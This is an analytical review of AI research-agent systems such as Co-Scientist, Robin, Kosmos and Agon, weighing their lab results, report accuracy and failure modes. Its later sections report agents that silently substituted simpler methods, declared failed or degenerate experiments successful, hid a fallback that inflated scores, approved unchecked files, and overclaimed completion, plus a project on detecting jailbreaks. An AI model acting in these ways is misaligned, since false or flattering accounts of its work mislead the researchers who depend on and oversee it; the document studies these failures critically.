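Laboratory results do not depend on the tournament's judges. The largest set concerned acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, for which Co-Scientist looked for new uses of existing drugs. The team gave 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who picked five with mechanisms that looked relevant to relapse and resistance to treatment. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish or killed them. Binimetinib was effective at very low concentrations in most of the cell lines, but an earlier clinical trial had already tested it in patients with relapsed or resistant AML and found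 limited benefit. Co-Scientist suggested using it as part of initial treatment instead.

Oncologists chose the five drugs, so the three successes cannot be credited to the ranking alone. Gottweis and colleagues also did not compare Co-Scientist with specialised drug-repurposing methods, which search data such as molecular signatures and drug interactions for new uses of existing drugs. They did not test drugs that oncologists had picked without the system's help, either. Many compounds harm cancer cells in a dish, so it is hard to say whether three out of five is a good result.

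In a harder test, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML. Experts again chose which candidates to test, this time three, and only one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The team measured the concentration needed to halve the cells' viability, so a lower number means a more potent drug:

| Cell line | Type | Concentration of KIRA6 (nM) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
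| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues stress that KIRA6 was 18 times more potent against KG-1a than against the control cells, which could allow a dose that harms the cancer and spares other cells. But KIRA6 was about five and ten times more potent against the control cells than against HL-60 and MOLM-13, respectively.

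The team also tested seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line the drugs mostly reinforced each other, but in a second the results were mixed and some drugs worked against each other. For liver fibrosis (scarring), experts selected three of the system's top-ranked hypotheses about which gene-regulating proteins to target. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced fibrosis in small laboratory-grown liver tissues without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

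The last test was to explain how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread among many species of bacteria. A research group had already found the answer, but nobody had published it. The DNA travels inside virus-like shells and can use the tails of different bacterial viruses to enter new hosts. Given the question and minimal background, Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

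That run evidently stayed on its question. But the laboratory tests all started from hypotheses that ranked near the top at the end of a completed run, so they do not show what the extra computing contributed. The rest of the two days added little if the right explanation appeared in the first hour and stayed at the top, but the long run was necessary if that explanation emerged only after many rounds of criticism and rewriting.

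## FutureHouse's Robin and Edison Scientific's Kosmos

The same group of researchers in San Francisco built Robin and Kosmos. They built Robin at FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific discovery, and Kosmos at Edison Scientific, a company that FutureHouse spun out in November 2025. Unlike Co-Scientist, both systems analyse experimental data, so they can make errors in code and statistics as well as in reasoning. Robin stops after each round so that people can do the laboratory work. The 2025 version of Kosmos ran for up to 12 hours without anyone intervening, and its makers designed it to stay coherent for longer than earlier systems.

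### Robin

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from the name of a disease. OpenAI's o4-mini writes general questions about the disease, and a literature agent called Crow answers them from published papers. Robin then lists ten possible causes and uses Crow to find how a laboratory could model each one in cells. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the results in pairs to pick the best laboratory test. Robin proposes 30 drugs for that test, a second literature agent called Falcon writes a detailed report on each, and Claude ranks them. People test the leading candidates and upload the data. An analysis agent called Finch writes and runs code to interpret the data, and Robin uses the findings to propose more drugs.

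The team applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make certain retinal cells engulf more debris. One of the first five candidates had this effect, and a second round led to ripasudil, a related drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased engulfment 7.5-fold, while a human analysis put the increase at 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two analyses as similar except for a background correction that made little difference, so the fourfold gap has no obvious explanation. In May 2026, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues added a note to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) that the version in *Nature* includes tests in primary human retinal cells. The drug would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature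 Asia.

Finch can also reach different results from the same data and prompt, so Robin can run ten separate analyses and combine them into a consensus. This reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake that most of the analyses share.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, identify limited sharing of context between agents as one of Robin's main weaknesses. In Edison Scientific's announcement of Kosmos, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) explain that a finite context window limits how many steps or logical leaps a system like Robin can make. The announcement doesn't describe a Robin run that lost coherence, and Robin had few opportunities to do so. Its agents called their tools in almost the same order every time, so the team rewrote the workflow as a fixed sequence. People also chose which drugs to test, used fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had proposed for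 the cells to engulf, and wrote the prompts for Finch.

### One cycle of Kosmos

Kosmos starts with a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that work in parallel. Some agents search the literature, and others analyse the data in a notebook, a file that combines code with its output. An agent's run on one task is called a rollout.

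When the rollouts finish, Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which its makers call a structured world model. It then queries this record to choose the next cycle's tasks. When a language model judges that the run has met its objective, Kosmos writes three or four reports on its main findings. Every statement in the reports cites a paper or a notebook, so a reader can trace it.

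An average Kosmos run includes 166 data-analysis rollouts, which execute about 42,000 lines of code, and 36 literature rollouts, which read 1,500 papers. That averages about 250 lines of code per analysis rollout and 42 papers per literature rollout. Kosmos divides the run into these short jobs and carries their results forward in the record, so the whole run doesn't have to fit in one context window.

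Most rollouts do not visibly contribute to the final reports. Each report typically has about 25 claims based on eight or nine rollouts, so four reports would use at most 36 of roughly 200. The rest may have ruled out bad ideas, guided later tasks, or been wasted. An error in an unused rollout need not harm the result if Kosmos leaves it out.

### Does the shared record keep a run together?

In one study, Kosmos sustained a line of inquiry over many steps. It received data on gene activity in mice aged 6 to 28 months and tried to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where early signs of Alzheimer's disease appear, are especially vulnerable. It first found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in these neurons than in more resilient ones. It then searched the literature and identified the gene's product as a flippase, a protein that moves lipids across the cell membrane. Another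 analysis showed that the gene became less active with age.

Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for this loss and found that nine of them declined too. It proposed that the decline exposes a lipid that signals microglia, the brain's immune cells, to remove the neuron. Finally, it looked for a matching change in microglia and found higher activity in genes involved in removing cells. Each of these analyses makes sense only given earlier findings, so those findings must have passed from one rollout to another.

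Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in an independent mouse dataset, though the changes were smaller. In human data, four of five repeated analyses supported it. Edison's own analysis agent did these checks, so they are less independent than an analysis by an outside group.

This is good evidence that Kosmos can stay on a subject, but it doesn't show that the world model is the reason. Mitchener and colleagues did not compare Kosmos with an otherwise identical system that had no world model, or with one that kept an ordinary list of summaries. They also did not name the language models Kosmos used, so better models could account for some of its advantage over Robin.

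Kosmos apparently does not carry its record over from one run to the next. In a study of solar cells, a person had to warn Kosmos in the instructions that it had previously miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's performance. The instructions also directed it to use the values in a summary table if its own calculations differed from them.

### How accurate were the reports?

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Scientists then tried to reproduce the data analyses with their own code, checked the literature claims against published papers, and judged whether the interpretations followed reasonably from the results. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited. If a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite answer.

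The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements. The counts in this table are inferred from the published percentages:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The gap between interpretation and the other two types of statement is still probably real, because if Kosmos were equally accurate at all three, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the statements as independent, but many came from the same report and some probably relied on the same analysis.

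The 57.9% is also generous, because the scientists were told to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct. Suppose that 85.5% of results are correct and 57.9% of interpretations follow from their results. If the errors are independent and each interpretation depends on one result, only about half of the interpretations would follow from correct results.

The abstract describes the evaluators as independent scientists. The paper's contribution statement credits ten co-authors, one of them from Edison, with scientific evaluation of Kosmos's output, but doesn't specify whether they took part in this test.

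### Wrong conclusions from available facts

In one example, Kosmos compared fats in the brains of cooled mice and mice kept warm. The share of one group of polyunsaturated fats was 0.3100 in the cooled mice and 0.2999 in the warm ones. In untreated mice it was 0.3063, which did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos concluded that the brain was remodelling its membranes in a way that could protect it from the cold. The evaluator rejected this because the difference between the cooled and warm mice was small and the untreated mice fell between them.

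All three numbers appeared in the context for the claim, so better memory would not have helped. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score for interpretation to a tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. A shared record can give a long run access to its earlier results, but it does not ensure that the conclusions drawn from them are sound.

The scientists judged each interpretation only against the report and a summary of its context, so they could not have noticed if a conclusion contradicted something that Kosmos had found in, say, the third cycle and then left out of the report. The errors they found are therefore mostly errors of judgment, and the test does not measure how often Kosmos lost track of its own findings.

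In a study of type 2 diabetes, Kosmos included a gene regulator called ATF3 in its proposed mechanism on weak statistical evidence. It had searched several databases to test whether any of 12 regulators targeted an unusual number of five genes near a protective genetic variant. One result for ATF3 reached p = 0.042, while another ATF3 match, from a database, gave p = 0.31. Unless the first figure already accounts for the number of tests, chance could easily have produced it. Other data later supported a connection between the variant and one of the genes, *SSR1*, but the evidence Mitchener and colleagues cite does not address ATF3's role.

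### Six months of work in one run

Edison's best-known claim is that a 20-cycle Kosmos run does about six months of a scientist's work. The claim is based on estimates from seven scientists who supplied research objectives, received the results and judged how long the same findings would have taken them. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months.

Mitchener and colleagues also calculated the time from the amount of work in a run. They allowed 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for each data analysis and 174 working hours in a month:

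(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

This estimate depends only on how much Kosmos does. A run that spent all its time on useless analyses would get the same score.

Rodriques and Hinks offer better evidence from three cases in which Kosmos reproduced earlier human findings. The original work took about four months in each case. In one, a study of brain chemistry in cooled mice, nine of Kosmos's top 15 substances were also in the human analysis's top 15, and the sizes of the changes agreed almost exactly. But Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that they don't know how much of those four months the scientists spent on the discovery. Kosmos also started from a dataset that people had already collected and prepared.

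### Do later cycles add as much as earlier ones?

The scaling claim rests on reports from cycles 5, 10 and 20. The collaborating groups counted the findings they considered valuable in each report. According to Mitchener and colleagues, the count grew linearly with the number of cycles. Rodriques and Hinks say the evaluation of the shorter runs was blinded, which should have reduced any bias towards longer runs.

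If the count grows linearly, later cycles add valuable findings at the same rate as earlier ones, which would be evidence against degradation, at least up to cycle 20. But three points can't establish the shape of a curve precisely, and the scientists decided for themselves what counted as one finding and whether it was valuable.

The count also leaves out worthless findings. Suppose, for illustration, that each block of five cycles adds three valuable findings, while the number of worthless ones it adds rises from two in the first block to ten in the fourth. The total number of valuable findings would grow linearly, but the valuable share of new findings would fall from 60% to 23%.

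The estimates of human time look less favourable. They roughly doubled as the number of cycles quadrupled from 5 to 20. If the first five cycles were worth about three months, each contributed around 0.6 months. The next 15 added another three months, or about 0.2 months each.

That drop could have occurred even if the later cycles were as good as the earlier ones. The questionnaire asked for the total time a laboratory would need, including reading the literature and developing ideas. A laboratory would do much of that work at the start, so even a short Kosmos report could save a lot of time. Equally good later findings could save less because the scientists would already know the field and the data.

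Mitchener and colleagues did not report accuracy by cycle. Their 79.4% accuracy figure comes from finished reports and is broken down only by type of statement. Because statements in the reports link to individual rollouts, the team could have grouped the analysis statements by the cycle of their source to see whether later analyses were less reproducible. A random sample of all rollouts would be better, because it would include work that Kosmos left out of its reports.

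### A run of 35 cycles

One of the seven showcased studies allows a rough comparison of early and late output. Kosmos ran for 35 cycles on protein data from people with Alzheimer's disease, and the team generated reports after cycles 8 and 35. They judged the findings from cycle 8 to form a more cohesive narrative than those from cycle 35. They wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier report, then used these and the rollouts from all 35 cycles to generate the final version.

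In this run, 27 more cycles made the report less cohesive, and people had to restore the earlier storyline. This was only one run, and the paper does not describe a blinded comparison. The later analyses may have been as accurate as the earlier ones. A language model could write a less cohesive report simply because it had to summarise four times as much material. Generating a report from only the last eight cycles would help show whether the research got worse or the report became harder to write.

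Rodriques and Hinks report a similar problem from their experience with Kosmos. They say it often follows unproductive tangents or pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that this becomes more likely as a run gets longer. They expect that the value of a run might start to fall after enough cycles.

Even if the failure rate stayed constant, a longer run would be more likely to include an unproductive line of research. The run's total value would fall only if something else happened too, such as bad findings displacing good ones in the final reports or leading Kosmos to choose worse tasks.

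Repeatedly analysing one dataset could have that effect even if Kosmos remembered everything. If each of the 166 analyses in an average run tested for an effect that didn't exist, about eight would appear to find one at the usual 5% significance threshold. Kosmos could then base its next tasks on these false results. It corrected for multiple tests within at least one analysis, a study of proteins and heart disease, but Mitchener and colleagues describe no correction across a whole run.

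Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs may not reach the same discoveries and that the wording of the objective can change the direction of the research. Edison's researchers often ran Kosmos several times on one objective to see what directions it would take. The seven showcased studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often a single run succeeds.

### An outside test in radiation biology

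Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They reconstructed each analysis and compared the result with those from thousands of randomly chosen genes or groups of genes. If random genes did as well, the hypothesis had little support. The second hypothesis involved two genes, so there were four claims in all:

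| Claim | Sample | Result | Random genes or groups that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts a cell's response to radiation through the protein p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| *OGT* predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| *CDO1* predicts how strongly radiation activates another group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
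| A 12-gene signature predicts when prostate cancer returns | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing | 1.66% |

Nusrat and Nusrat judged the *CDO1* claim well supported and the p53 claim false. They considered the cancer signature uncertain. It ranked patients better than most random signatures, but 37% of random signatures had at least as large an effect on risk.

The evidence on both the p53 and *CDO1* claims is weaker than those verdicts suggest. Four cell lines can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance 2 times in 24, or about 8%. An ordinary rank correlation test on four lines therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. The data fail to support the p53 claim but can hardly rule it out. Kosmos was wrong to present a pattern in four cell lines as an interesting discovery.

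Nusrat and Nusrat tested *CDO1* on the same data that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos chose the gene because it had one of the strongest correlations in the dataset, the gene would naturally beat most random genes. Testing it in other cell lines would be much more informative.

Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and the study did not compare short runs with long ones. But it shows how a reproducible statement can still mislead. A scientist could repeat Kosmos's calculation on the *OGT* gene, get the same correlation and mark the statement as supported, even though about a third of random genes would give as strong a correlation.

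### The 2026 redesign

White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, describe a substantially different system. They say the earlier version, which they call "Legacy Kosmos", worked for days from a single prompt, longer than the 12-hour maximum in the 2025 paper. They also recall that when someone asked whether it was safe to take two Claritin allergy tablets in one day, Kosmos built a complex model of how the drug moves through the body, using patents and clinical trial results. It stayed on the subject but misjudged how much work the question needed, and it would have made that mistake at the start.

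The new Kosmos keeps the world model but puts it in a persistent agent that writes its own code and talks to the user during the project. It can send work to subagents, which have separate computing environments but share files with it. The earlier version relied on specialised agents with tools that people had built for them. White and colleagues say that language models have become good enough at coding to make most of those tools unnecessary.

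Users of the 2025 version could not intervene between cycles, so a scientist who would have recognised an unproductive tangent in cycle 6 had to wait for the final report. Users can now redirect the work as soon as a problem appears. This could make long projects more useful even if Kosmos is no better at interpreting its results, because a person can supply some of the judgment it lacks. It also makes the system's own coherence harder to measure, since the user can remind it of the goal or correct its mistakes. White and colleagues give no new accuracy figures, so the 79.4% applies only to the older design.

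## Four attempts at autonomous machine-learning papers

The AI Scientist and Kosmos papers mostly present selected runs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four projects, three of which failed, and quotes the agents' own notes on what went wrong. The projects tested how far language models could take a research idea with very little scaffolding. The successful one became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an online conference that required an AI system as first author.

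Trehan and Chopra sort the failures into six kinds. Agents fell back on familiar software and methods from their training data. They replaced the planned method with a simpler one when they met an obstacle ("implementation drift"). They lost track of earlier decisions. They declared failed experiments successful ("overexcitement"). They lacked the practical knowledge of people who work in a field and "scientific taste", which here mostly means the ability to notice that an experiment cannot answer its question.

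### Six agents and a shared folder

All six agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because of its long context window. The first agent combined two published papers into an idea, the second turned the idea into testable hypotheses, and the third wrote a plan. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote the code and ran it on Modal, a cloud computing service. A fourth agent evaluated the output. If the experiment failed, a fifth could revise the idea or the hypotheses. The sixth outlined the paper, and Claude Code wrote it section by section.

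The agents shared a folder that held the idea, the plan, the code and the results. Each agent's prompt listed the files, and the agent chose which to open. A decision could therefore be saved on disk but missing from an agent's context window because the agent had not opened the right file.

People chose the four ideas, starting from more than 135 papers and asking the authors of the source papers for their opinions.

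| Project | Aim | Runs | Outcome | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Teach game-playing agents to communicate with unfamiliar partners | 2 | Failed during execution | Implementation drift, training-data habits |
| WM-1 | Combine a world model with tree search | 1 | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift, poor scientific taste |
| WM-2 | Train a world model with a new objective | 1 | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift, training-data habits |
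| AS-1 | Detect attempts to bypass a model's safety training | 2 | Published | Training-data habits, memory and context |

In these projects, a world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. It is unrelated to the record of findings that Kosmos keeps.

### How WM-1 lost its tree search

WM-1 was meant to plan in environments where the same action can have different results. On slippery ice, for example, a step north might end in a pit, and a model that predicts only the average result can underestimate that danger. The idea was to put STORM, an existing world model that handles randomness, inside Differentiable Tree Search, which plans by looking ahead along branches of possible actions. Because the search is differentiable, the training signal from a bad plan passes back through it and corrects the world model too.

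An author of one source paper liked the idea but warned that it would need a lot of compute and be hard to debug. The agents still planned to carry it out in six hours on one GPU.

Claude Code first got the mathematics of the model's internal state wrong, which produced matrices of incompatible sizes. Then the planner, which was built to handle one state at a time, received states in batches, which multiplied the work by the batch size. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1% of the training steps. At that rate, training would have taken more than 100 hours, at least 17 times the time limit.

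The slowness was a real obstacle, but Claude Code could have fixed the batching or reduced the search depth, which the plan had set far too high, at 50,000. Instead it treated the slowness as an error in the method and rewrote the program as an actor-critic, a standard design in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out. The new program still trained its parts jointly, but it no longer included the tree search the project was supposed to test.

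Claude Code described the rewrite as a new strategy that kept the project's core idea of joint optimisation, which suggests that it had not forgotten the plan and treated the substitute as close enough. A reminder of the plan would therefore probably not have changed much, but an instruction to stop and ask before replacing the main method might have.

The evaluation agent flagged the substitution. It called the method's name a misnomer and requested documentation of the change, though it judged the change pragmatic and technically sound. It also found that the new method and the baseline both had a catastrophe rate of zero in the test environment, a small grid game called FrozenLake. Even a faithful tree search could not have beaten that baseline. This second flaw came from the plan and would have ruined a run of any length.

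### Drift without a long run

WM-1's trouble began with a long training job, which is different from a long autonomous run. When training takes hours, an agent has to judge from outside whether a slow program is broken, and it can get this wrong on the first day. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) made related mistakes. It sometimes ended its turn after only submitting a job, or mistook a queued job for a running one. Such errors can occur early in a run, but tests in which every program finishes in seconds would miss them.

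MARL-1 drifted even earlier, in the first version of the code. The agent had to put a complex experiment with the card game Hanabi into a single file. In two separate runs it produced only a bare skeleton, with a note in one file that the program was not expected to play well.

In MARL-1, a habit from training data also led the model to keep installing a Hanabi library that is no longer maintained. After people told it to use an alternative, it would do so until an unrelated error occurred, then attribute the error to the new library and switch back. Trehan and Chopra write that these habits override instructions "across long contexts", so distance from the instruction may have contributed. But they did not compare recent instructions with older ones, and the model had also failed to follow new instructions in other projects.

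### How one substitution spread in WM-2

WM-2 started from Dreamer, a system that learns a world model by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The plan was to compare the original and reconstructed images using a vision-language model's representations of them, so that the world model would capture less irrelevant detail. One researcher consulted said that this was among the first things they had tried, and that such objectives can miss fine detail needed for control.

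The experiment needed a working copy of Dreamer for comparison. The original used TensorFlow, a neural-network library, but a prompt mentioned modern practices, and the agent rewrote the whole baseline in PyTorch, another library. The rewrite introduced several errors. The part that reconstructs images produced them at 31 by 31 pixels, then 79 by 79, instead of the required 64 by 64. Worse, the program passed the learner dummy rewards of zero instead of the task's rewards. The network that estimates future reward had nothing to learn from, training of the network that chooses actions became unstable, and the evaluation scores were meaningless.

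In another error, a `.detach()` call kept the new objective's gradients from reaching the image decoder it was supposed to train. The experiment therefore compared a broken baseline with a method whose central feature was disabled.

Some of these problems came from the plan rather than the switch to PyTorch. The plan assumed that Dreamer could train on a fixed set of recordings of random behaviour, but Dreamer has to collect new experience as it improves, so even a perfect copy of the original code would have had the same problem. Several faults were introduced at different points, and they all appeared together at evaluation because nobody had tested the baseline before building on it.

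### The project that succeeded

AS-1 looked for a way to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The hypothesis was that a jailbreak creates a conflict inside the model, so its answers to the same prompt should vary in meaning. Semantic entropy measures this variation:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of answers with meaning i. If five answers split into two refusals, two that comply and one that hedges, H is about 1.05. Five refusals with the same meaning give zero.

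The detector missed 85–98% of harmful prompts. The revision agent then changed the project's question from whether the detector works to why it fails. The detector failed mainly because well-trained models often answer jailbreaks with the same stock refusal, and it classifies prompts that get consistent answers as safe.

This was a sensible response to a negative result. The project was also easier because it involved sampling and analysing answers, with no complicated model to train. Trehan and Chopra picked it because they thought the system could finish it. By then they had also started giving each project several hypotheses instead of one, so one failed hypothesis no longer ended the work.

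Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions (Trehan and Chopra give 254). Three AI reviewers gave the paper 4, 6 and 4 on a six-point scale, and a human expert gave it 4. GPT-5, one of the AI reviewers, gave submissions an average of only 2.30, so the paper did well by the conference's standards.

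But people helped produce the paper. On the conference's checklist, Trehan and Chopra rated the writing as at least 95% AI, with only minor copy-editing by people. Elsewhere they describe editing it jointly with Claude Code in two rounds, the second to tone down exaggerated claims. A person also had to point out degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results that the agents had overlooked. So the reviewers judged a paper from which people had already removed some of the system's typical faults.

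### What the agents lost track of

As sessions went on and files accumulated, agents forgot settings, decisions and work they had already finished. For example, the plan specified hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, but Claude Code often made up its own as it wrote the code. Experiments then ran with different settings, and even the people in charge found it hard to tell which settings each experiment used.

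Claude Code also lost track of functions it had written earlier. It called them with the wrong arguments, calculated a metric in a way that no longer matched the original, or reimplemented code that already existed. When writing the paper, the agent worked from recent files and results and did not go back to the early versions of the idea and hypotheses. The draft was a list of experiments with no explanation of why they were run.

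Of the failures in the study, these are the most likely to be failures of coherence. But most of the missing facts were still in the folder, so the agent could have looked them up. The invented hyperparameters might also reflect a coding habit, since a lot of published code sets its own defaults. The wrong function calls are harder to explain that way, because the agent had written the functions itself.

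Memory and context appear among the main failures of only AS-1, the one project that succeeded. The other three ended before anyone wrote a paper, so they may have stopped before memory became their biggest problem. Lost context could also be less harmful than implementation drift, since it didn't prevent AS-1's publication.

### Settings files and session logs

The first remedy was a configuration file containing all the settings, with a reminder in every task prompt for the agent to consult it. This helped, but the reminder depended on Claude Code following its general instruction file, which it sometimes ignored.

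The second was a log. At the end of each session, Claude Code had to record the work it had completed, the decisions it had made and why, and the exact names of the files it had changed. It could not delete, overwrite or summarise old entries. Trehan and Chopra also told it to leave out next steps and record only what it had done.

The ban on summaries avoids the losses that compaction can cause, but it also means that the record only grows. As the logs lengthened, the many files the agents had produced became hard to manage, and Trehan and Chopra concluded that such systems need proper file management.

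*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes the opposite remedy. The agent's long sessions kept hitting limits on how much text it could process in a given time, so the researchers reduced what it reread at each turn and gave it a compact summary of the project's state. This made the record manageable again, but anything the summary omitted was harder to find. Neither study compared the two approaches on the same work.

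### Failures with the evidence in the folder

In WM-2, agents went ahead with the comparison although the baseline performed 95% below its published level. The evaluation agent concluded afterwards that this made the result worthless. The system could therefore detect the problem but checked for it too late, so better memory would not have prevented the failure.

WM-1 used a single random seed. Neural networks trained from different random starting points can perform quite differently, so one run of each method cannot show whether an improvement is real or due to luck. This mistake could have happened at any stage, including the first.

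Agents also declared success on plainly degenerate output, such as an error of exactly zero or results based on dummy rewards. Trehan and Chopra traced this partly to the evaluator's reliance on reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs, which meant an overly positive report could hide a failed run. Making the evaluator read the raw logs is a simple remedy for this loss of information between stages, but the loss does not explain why the reports were overly positive.

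### Does training for agreeableness explain the optimism?

Trehan and Chopra suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to describe bad results too favorably. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, so the model could learn this habit if people prefer agreeable answers. Trehan and Chopra did not test this explanation themselves.

There is good evidence that RLHF can have this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared Llama-3-8b's claims before and after RLHF. The share of positive claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown. However, Llama-3-8b is a small model, and it was not doing research.

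*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a mechanism. Suppose that before this training a share p of a model's answers endorse a belief stated in the prompt. Let r₁ be the average reward for answers that endorse it and r₀ the average for those that don't. The initial push towards endorsement is then proportional to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

If raters favour agreement even slightly (r₁ > r₀), training makes the model agree more often. A hypothesis in a research prompt could plausibly have the same effect as a belief stated by a user.

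AS-1 fits this account poorly, because its behavior looks more like promoting its own work than agreeing with anybody. It gave up its original hypothesis when the results contradicted it, then overstated the importance of the paper reporting that the hypothesis had failed.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) attributes overclaiming to a wider cause, a pressure to appear finished in all the training that follows a model's initial training on text. On this view, a model learns to appear finished whenever that earns a reward, whether a person or a program judges the work. GPT-5.6 models claimed to have finished a review in 48.4% of the runs in which they had not. OpenAI released these models after reporting that it had reduced false claims in an older model, o3, by rewarding honest admissions of failure.

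Models also vary greatly in optimism, though presumably all of them had some training of this kind. At Agents4Science, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave submissions an average score of 4.23, nearly two points more than GPT-5 gave the same papers. Bianchi and colleagues quote it calling one paper "technically flawless" when a human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or cherry-picked. Yet the same model judged WM-2 harshly when it served as Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agent. That agent was explicitly told to check whether the code implemented the hypothesis, so what a model has to check may matter as much as how agreeable it is.

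Agreeableness is probably part of the explanation, but a tendency that comes from training is present from the first step of a run.

### Similar failures in Agon

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) reports many of the same problems in a much larger system. Agon runs research projects in repeated cycles, in which a scientist agent plans, a coder agent runs the experiments and an auditor agent checks them. When methods timed out, the coder replaced them with simpler ones without telling the scientist. It also chose hyperparameters without reading the plan. The writing agent drafted a paper from recent logs.

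This part of the account may not independently confirm Trehan and Chopra's findings. Sun and colleagues do not cite them, but several of the categories and examples in the two papers are almost identical, including the phrase "eureka instinct" and the paper that reads like a list of experiments.

Agon's robotics project aimed to train a router, a program that picks one of several existing robot models for each task. The question was whether a router could beat the best single model by choosing only among weaker ones. The project took 146 cycles over about three weeks. According to a note in the paper, Agon itself generated the detailed history of the project, which is a reason to treat it with some caution, although the main text mentions several of the same failures.

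In one episode, the coder's program contained a hidden fallback. Whenever the router was unsure, the program used the strongest model, which the experiment was supposed to exclude. The scientist reported the inflated scores as progress until a person found them implausibly high and read the code. The coder then removed one route to the strongest model but left another. About ten cycles of work had to be discarded. The substitution in WM-1 was recorded, but this one could be seen only by comparing the code with the plan.

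Sun and colleagues classify implementation drift as a problem that a second, critical agent can repair. WM-1's evaluation agent is evidence for this view, but the fallback in Agon is not, because people discovered it on 9 June even though Agon had had an auditor since 31 May.

Agon also repeated WM-2's mistake on a larger scale. It trained routers, drew conclusions and took a paper draft through several rounds of review before people noticed that it had never finished measuring the best single model.

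In the most informative episode, Agon drafted a manuscript even though the project had met none of the six statistical thresholds that people had required before any writing began. The auditor had approved the project after confirming that the folders existed and counting the files, but it had not opened them, and more than 30 metrics files contained only placeholders. Four research directions that people had written into the project's state file had also disappeared when an agent updated it, and nobody had carried them out.

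The missing directions are a true loss of coherence, since the instructions were no longer in the current record. The empty files are different because the evidence was available all along. When Sun and colleagues later gave a single model the same files and asked it only to decide the next step, it opened the metrics files and found the problem at once. In the original run, each agent had apparently left the check to another.

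File management also became a serious problem. Results were scattered across three servers in several formats, and the system trained on outdated data because it could not tell which version was current. Even after people had organised the files, the writing agent kept using the wrong ones until it received exact paths. Of all Agon's failures, this one is most obviously connected to the length of the run, because every cycle adds more files that the system can confuse with the right one.

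Some of the decline followed failed attempts and had nothing to do with forgetting. After repeated failures, Agon sometimes stopped to wait for a human decision it didn't need, or announced that it was ready to write the paper while key experiments were unfinished. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* became cautious after its first bold attempt failed, and its caution reinforced itself until people intervened. If the record of past failures causes this behavior, remembering more could make a long run worse.

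### How much four projects can show

One success in four gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 70% for the success rate, and that assumes the projects were a random sample, although people selected all four. Trehan and Chopra identified the failures by reading and observing but didn't count them, so we don't know how common each kind is. They also changed the system between projects and ran no ablations, so AS-1 may have succeeded because of the set of hypotheses, the logs, the easier topic or luck.

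The models date from 2025, and newer ones may drift less. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) still reported instruction drift, in which an agent stops following rules it was given.

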